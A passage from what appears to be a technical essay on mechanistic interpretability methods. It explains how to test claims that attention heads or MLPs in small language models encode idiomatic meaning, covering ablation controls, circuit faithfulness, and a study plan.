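| Explanation | Normalised length of $D$ | Late $D$ without the early heads |
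|---|---|---|
| Vectors only get longer | Flat after the early layers | Mostly disappears |
| Later layers amplify early writes | Rises in later layers | Mostly disappears |
| Later layers build the surplus separately | Rises in later layers | Mostly remains |

Step 4 tests whether the prediction still uses the idiom's vectors at that depth. If $D$ is large after layer 8 but replacing the vectors there leaves "old" as likely as before, later tokens have already copied the information needed for the prediction. The late surplus would then be real but would not affect this prediction. We could repeat step 2 with bare phrases to test the effect of the surrounding text. Running it in Llama 3.2-1B as well would show whether the models differ.

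Step 3 needs the usual controls, which are ablations of other heads from the same layers and a comparison with names such as "Red Cross".

If most of the late $D$ remains, other early heads may have taken over. We could rule this out by blocking attention from "the" and "bucket" to "kick" in every head of layers 0 to 3. If $D$ still appears later, the later layers can get information about the verb without the early ones. Blocking the same attention in every layer is a useful check that the code works, because "bucket" then has no way to receive information about the verb and $D$ should be exactly zero.

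Pythia-1B's saved checkpoints would allow the same test at different stages of training. If the chosen heads already make "old" more likely in an early checkpoint while the late $D$ is still weak, the figurative prediction would not need a strong late surplus. If both appear at about the same time, that would be only weak evidence for amplification, since many abilities improve together during training. Ablating the early heads in each checkpoint would show whether the late vector depends on them from the start.

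## Checking a claim that a component builds idiomatic meaning

Suppose a researcher reports that an attention head or MLP feature writes the synergy vector of "kick the bucket". A component that links verbs to their objects, recognises familiar phrases or has a large output at every token could produce the same result. These explanations predict different outcomes on the right controls, so we can test them one at a time.

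### Comparing idioms with other phrases

We need a score that also works for literal phrases. One option is $R$, the fraction of the first word's effect on the last token that passes through the component. We can measure this effect by replacing the first word, such as "kick" with "lift" in "kick the bucket" or "salt" with "sugar" in "salt and pepper".

The first check compares $R$ for idioms with $R$ for matched literal phrases. If $R$ is as high for "kick the basket" as for "kick the bucket", the component probably links verbs with objects in any phrase, as head (2,0) in Gomes's study may do.

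A component that passes this test may still respond only to how familiar a phrase is, so the next controls are common literal phrases, which should have the same grammar as the idiom. For example, "salt and pepper" is a good control for "bread and butter" (meaning a livelihood), and "kick the ball" is a good control for "kick the bucket."

Mi and colleagues use two measures that help with the matching. They count how often an idiom occurs in a large web corpus, including variants such as the passive, and they calculate the log probability of its last word given the context. Frequency alone didn't explain when their models' representations of idioms became stable during training, so matching phrases only on frequency is not enough. With many phrases, we can fit

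$$R_p = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{idiom}_p + \beta_2 \log \text{freq}_p + \beta_3 \log P(\text{last word}_p) + \text{error}$$

where $\text{idiom}_p$ is 1 for idioms and 0 for literal phrases. If $\beta_1$ is close to zero, familiarity explains the component's apparent preference for idioms. This only works if some literal phrases are as common and predictable as the idioms.

*Revisiting a Pain in the Neck* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that combines existing collections of idioms, noun compounds such as "olive oil" and habitual combinations such as "heavy rain". It is a convenient source of phrases, but the labels need checking, because people chose the labelled answer only 71% of the time in its multiple-choice test on idioms.

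The next check is to measure $R$ on names such as "Red Cross". If $R$ is as high for names as for idioms, the component may still write the surplus of "kick the bucket", but "idiom head" would be the wrong label.

We can also put the idiom in a literal context, as in "The roof was leaking again. He kicked the bucket". The context has to come first to affect the vector at "bucket". If the component gives the same output as in a figurative context, it may only detect the words "kicked" and "bucket".

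A component may retrieve an idiom's figurative meaning automatically, whatever the context. In Llama 3.2-1B, Oh and colleagues found that ablating early attention lowered the probability of figurative words, $F$, by up to 0.33 after a figurative context and by up to 0.32 after a literal one. For early MLPs, the largest falls were 0.62 and 0.33, respectively. Since $F$ starts lower in literal contexts, these layers seem to retrieve at least some figurative meaning even when the context rules it out. We therefore shouldn't reject the claim just because the component stays active in a literal context. The case against the claim is stronger if the component's output also has nothing in common with its output for "he died".

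The last comparison uses idioms that played no part in the search. Llama 3.2-1B has 512 attention heads. If none of them had any effect and each measured average had a standard error of 0.03, the most extreme head would appear to change $F$ by about 0.09 in the expected direction by chance. On new idioms, its measured effect would be around zero. Oh and colleagues describe no such split between idioms for choosing heads and idioms for testing them. Idioms with the same meaning, such as "kick the bucket" and "bite the dust", should go in the same half. Otherwise, a component that represents dying could be mistaken for one that handles idioms in general.

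### Comparing the component with others

Ablating almost any early head will disturb the model somewhat, and ablating a head with a long output vector will disturb it more. Each chosen head should therefore be compared with random heads from the same layer whose output vectors are about as long at the idiom's tokens. The random heads in the experiment by Oh and colleagues were mostly in later layers, so they don't work as controls of this kind. If ablating many of the random sets has as large an effect as ablating the chosen set, the researcher has only shown that the layer is sensitive to ablation.

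The number of heads in a layer limits this test. Gemma 2-2B has eight heads per layer, so even if head (2,0) had the largest effect in layer 2, a randomly chosen head would rank first one time in eight. In Llama 3.2-1B, with 32 heads per layer, the chance is about 3%. A layer has only one MLP, so we must compare it with random groups of its own neurons, or compare its effects on different phrases.

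Ablating a component can harm a model's handling of idioms more than ablating random components does, even if the component isn't specific to idioms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were consistent across examples of a task, and that ablating the components shared across examples did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size. But the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. For idioms, we should therefore also ablate the same components in unrelated tasks, such as recalling capitals, and test neurons or features on several sentences per idiom.

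A component can also look unimportant because another one replaces it. Suppose ablating head A or head B alone lowers $F$ by 0.02, but ablating both lowers it by 0.30. Anyone who tested the heads separately would dismiss them both. If $E$ is the effect of an ablation, the interaction is

$$I = E(A, B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

which here is 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.26. A positive value suggests that the heads back each other up. A negative value suggests that they work in sequence. In the invented model, ablating the head removes 86% of the synergy vector, ablating the MLP removes 71%, and ablating both removes 86%, so $I$ is −71%.

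With 20 candidate heads, there are only 190 pairs to test, but a backup head may not be among the 20. To look for one, we can ablate head A while holding all other heads at their original outputs. If $F$ falls much further than it did when the other heads could change, some other head was compensating.

Oh and colleagues copied the heads and MLPs only together, but the same formula can separate their effects. We copy the heads alone, the MLPs alone, and then both into the literal paraphrase, and calculate the interaction from the three changes in $F$.

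### Linking the vector to the model's predictions

A head or MLP may write several things at "bucket", so removing its whole output doesn't show that the prediction depends on the synergy vector. A more precise test removes only the part along that vector:

$$\mathbf{c}' = \mathbf{c} - \big[(\mathbf{c} - \bar{\mathbf{c}}) \cdot \hat{g}\big]\,\hat{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ is the component's output for the idiom, $\bar{\mathbf{c}}$ is its average output for matched literal phrases, and $\hat{g}$ is the unit synergy vector. Suppose $\hat{g}$ is (0, 1), the MLP writes (0.5, 2.6) for "kick the bucket", and its average for literal phrases is (0.5, 0.1). The new output is (0.5, 0.1), which keeps the value for physical action and lowers the value for death to the literal average.

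We then compute a figurative score, which is the average logit of the figurative words minus that of unrelated words, and a literal score, computed the same way for the literal words. If the component supplies idiomatic meaning that the model uses, the figurative score should fall while the literal score stays about the same. If both fall, we have probably damaged the model's processing of the whole phrase. If neither changes, the prediction may not depend on the component's output, or later components may have compensated.

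The same change should also leave the model's predictions on ordinary text about as accurate as before. For comparison, we can remove an equally long part of the output in a random direction or along another idiom's synergy vector. If those changes lower the figurative score just as much, the direction we tested has no special role.

Steering, which Jansma tested on phrase embeddings, is weaker evidence because a model can respond to a direction it doesn't normally use. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues on an "interpretability illusion" of this kind, in which a patch appears to work because it activates a dormant pathway.

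An example with two-number vectors shows the problem. Suppose the idiom's vector is (1, 0), the literal phrase's is (0, 0), and later layers respond only to the second number. If we copy only the part along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the idiom, the literal phrase's vector becomes (0.5, 0.5). The prediction changes because the second number is no longer 0, although the model never used that number to distinguish the two phrases.

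Removing the diagonal part from the idiom has the same flaw, because it leaves (0.5, −0.5). A useful check is to copy the whole vector, which gives (1, 0) and has no effect on the prediction. If a single direction has a much larger effect than the complete output that contains it, we should suspect a dormant pathway.

The synergy vector avoids the problem in this example. The second number is 0 in all four runs, so it cancels, and the synergy vector lies entirely along the first number. A direction trained to change the model's prediction can still have the problem, and so can an average over other idioms, which may include numbers that never vary for this one.

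### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers who claim to have found a whole circuit have to meet three further standards. The circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model when we ablate everything else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is a difference between two logits, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component ablated. If "old" leads "angry" by 2.0 in the full model, by 0.2 with everything ablated and by 1.6 with only the circuit intact, $f$ is 1.4/1.8, or 0.78.

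A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. To test this, we ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model. If "old" still leads by 1.7, the remaining components can produce most of the original lead without the circuit. Backup components make this result common. A circuit that includes only one of two interchangeable heads may be perfectly faithful but incomplete.

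Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. The full model is perfectly faithful to itself, so a high $f$ means little unless we also know the circuit's size. If two components back each other up, dropping either one alone changes nothing, even if the circuit needs at least one of them. Dropping components one at a time is therefore not a sufficient test. We have to drop one backup first and then check whether dropping the other changes the result.

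Mueller and colleagues account for circuit size by calculating $f$ for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections. They also separate two goals that researchers often call by the same name: finding components that help with the task, and reproducing everything the model does, including what hurts its performance. For idioms, leaving out a head that supports the literal reading could raise $f$ above 1, which is an improvement under the first goal but an error under the second.

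### How reliable the search methods are

The benchmark covers four tasks, none of them about phrase meaning. The table shows some of its results on completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John. The error is the average distance of $f$ from 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The last column comes from a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit. It gives the probability that a method ranks a connection in that circuit above one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5.

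| Method | Error, GPT-2 Small | Error, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate for each connection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients for each connection | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients for whole heads and MLPs | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

Patching each connection measures its effect exactly, but this method did poorly in Qwen2.5-0.5B and did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method was too slow to run on enough examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together. The second reason applies equally when researchers test idiom heads one at a time. Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs scored badly partly because including a head or MLP means including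 all its connections, which makes a small circuit impossible.

In one test, sparse autoencoder features also did worse than the ordinary dimensions of the residual stream. Mueller and colleagues swapped selected parts of the residual stream in Gemma 2-2B to change which answer position the model represented on easy science questions. Averaged over layers, this worked in 63% of cases with ordinary dimensions and 54% with autoencoder features. An answer's position is very different from a phrase's meaning, but a search for idiom features should include a comparison with ordinary dimensions or neurons.

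There may also be no single correct circuit to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every possible explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of the same circuit. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so we don't know how far this result applies to language models. But finding one faithful idiom circuit doesn't show that the model has no others.

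In real language models, the result also depends on which sentences the researcher uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured this in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2-1B by repeatedly resampling the examples with replacement and rerunning the search. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561, so two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. On average, a circuit's answer differed from the full model's in 44% of cases. The Llama models were less stable than GPT-2 Small, which is a concern for idiom research because Oh and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.2-1B.

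Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied between inputs by about half its average. With the fast gradient estimates, the variation was often larger than the average. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 over at least 100 redraws. They note that the measure weights all connections equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still score low if its minor connections keep changing.

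Rewording the prompts gave a higher average similarity of 0.799, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the study reworded prompts for only two of its three tasks. The higher figure therefore doesn't refute the finding in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that circuits change with the template.

A low score on new sentences can also have more than one cause. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a GPT-2 circuit for two-person sentences like the one about Mary and John had a faithfulness of −0.28 on passive versions. A circuit found on the passive sentences themselves scored even lower, at −0.52, so the first circuit's low score may not be a failure to generalise. When a circuit does badly on held-out idioms, we should therefore also run the search on those idioms to see whether it finds a better circuit.

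A high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a circuit is the right one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four search methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks, producing 1,680 circuits. The worse of two circuits sometimes had the higher faithfulness score, even when both were the same size and came from the same method. *CircuitKIT* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods, so its software reports results for several ablations side by side.

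*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects were particularly effective in a competition based on the benchmark. For idioms, these methods are good enough to suggest candidates, but the evidence for any candidate should come from phrases and controls that the search never used.

### A study plan

Llama 3.2-1B is a good choice for a first study because Oh and colleagues have published a list of 20 idiom heads for it, and its layers have enough heads for matched controls. The study needs about 200 idioms, half for the search and half for the test. With 100 test idioms, it has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.14 in $F$ if the effects vary as much as in their patching experiment, where the standard deviation was 0.49. Each idiom needs three matched literal phrases, one familiar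 literal phrase and several sentence templates. The study also needs about 100 names.

The work would go as follows:

1. Before looking at any components, drop idioms whose synergy vector is no longer than those of their literal controls or points away from the plain paraphrase.
2. On the search half, calculate every head's and MLP's direct share and the effect of ablating it. Add the 20 published heads and the MLPs of layers 1 to 3 to the candidates.
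3. Repeat the selection on 100 redraws of the search idioms, and keep components that appear in at least 80.
4. Write down the final list, the layer for measuring the synergy vector, the templates and the thresholds below.
5. On the test half, ablate the chosen components singly, in pairs and all together, with heads and MLPs also tested separately. Do the same with 1,000 random sets of heads, matched for layer and output length.
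6. Calculate $R$ for the idioms, literal phrases and names, and run the idioms again in literal contexts.
7. Remove only the part of each output along the idiom's synergy vector, then an equally long part in random directions.

Step 5 is practical in a model this small. Testing 1,000 random sets on 100 idioms takes 200,000 short runs per template, because each necessity measurement needs one run with "kick" and one with "lift".

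Researchers should run the test half only once. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* warns that estimates from a fixed sample can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and keep refining their hypotheses. It instead proposes a statistical method that remains valid however often they look at the results.

The thresholds below are judgement calls. $N$ is the fraction of the synergy difference between "kick the bucket" and "lift the bucket" that disappears when we ablate the chosen components.

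| Average result on the test idioms | Threshold |
|---|---|
| $N$ for the whole set | 0.30 |
| $N$ for the chosen heads minus $N$ for matched random heads | 0.20 |
| $R$ for idioms minus $R$ for matched literal phrases | 0.10 |
| The same difference for familiar literal phrases, adjusted for frequency and predictability | 0.10 |
| Fall in $F$ after removing the part along the synergy vector, beyond the fall for random directions | 0.05 |

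The result is positive if the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the threshold in every row, the literal score falls by less than half as much as the figurative score, and predictions on ordinary text get no worse than with random directions. The result is negative if the interval lies entirely below the threshold in any row. Any other result is undecided, including an effect that is not significant, since a small study could easily miss a real effect.

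The comparison with names determines how broad a positive claim can be. If $R$ is at least 0.10 higher for idioms than for names, again with the whole interval above the threshold, the researcher can describe the components as specific to idioms. Otherwise, the claim should cover fixed expressions in general. If the result is undecided, the researcher should next test new idioms with the same components and thresholds.
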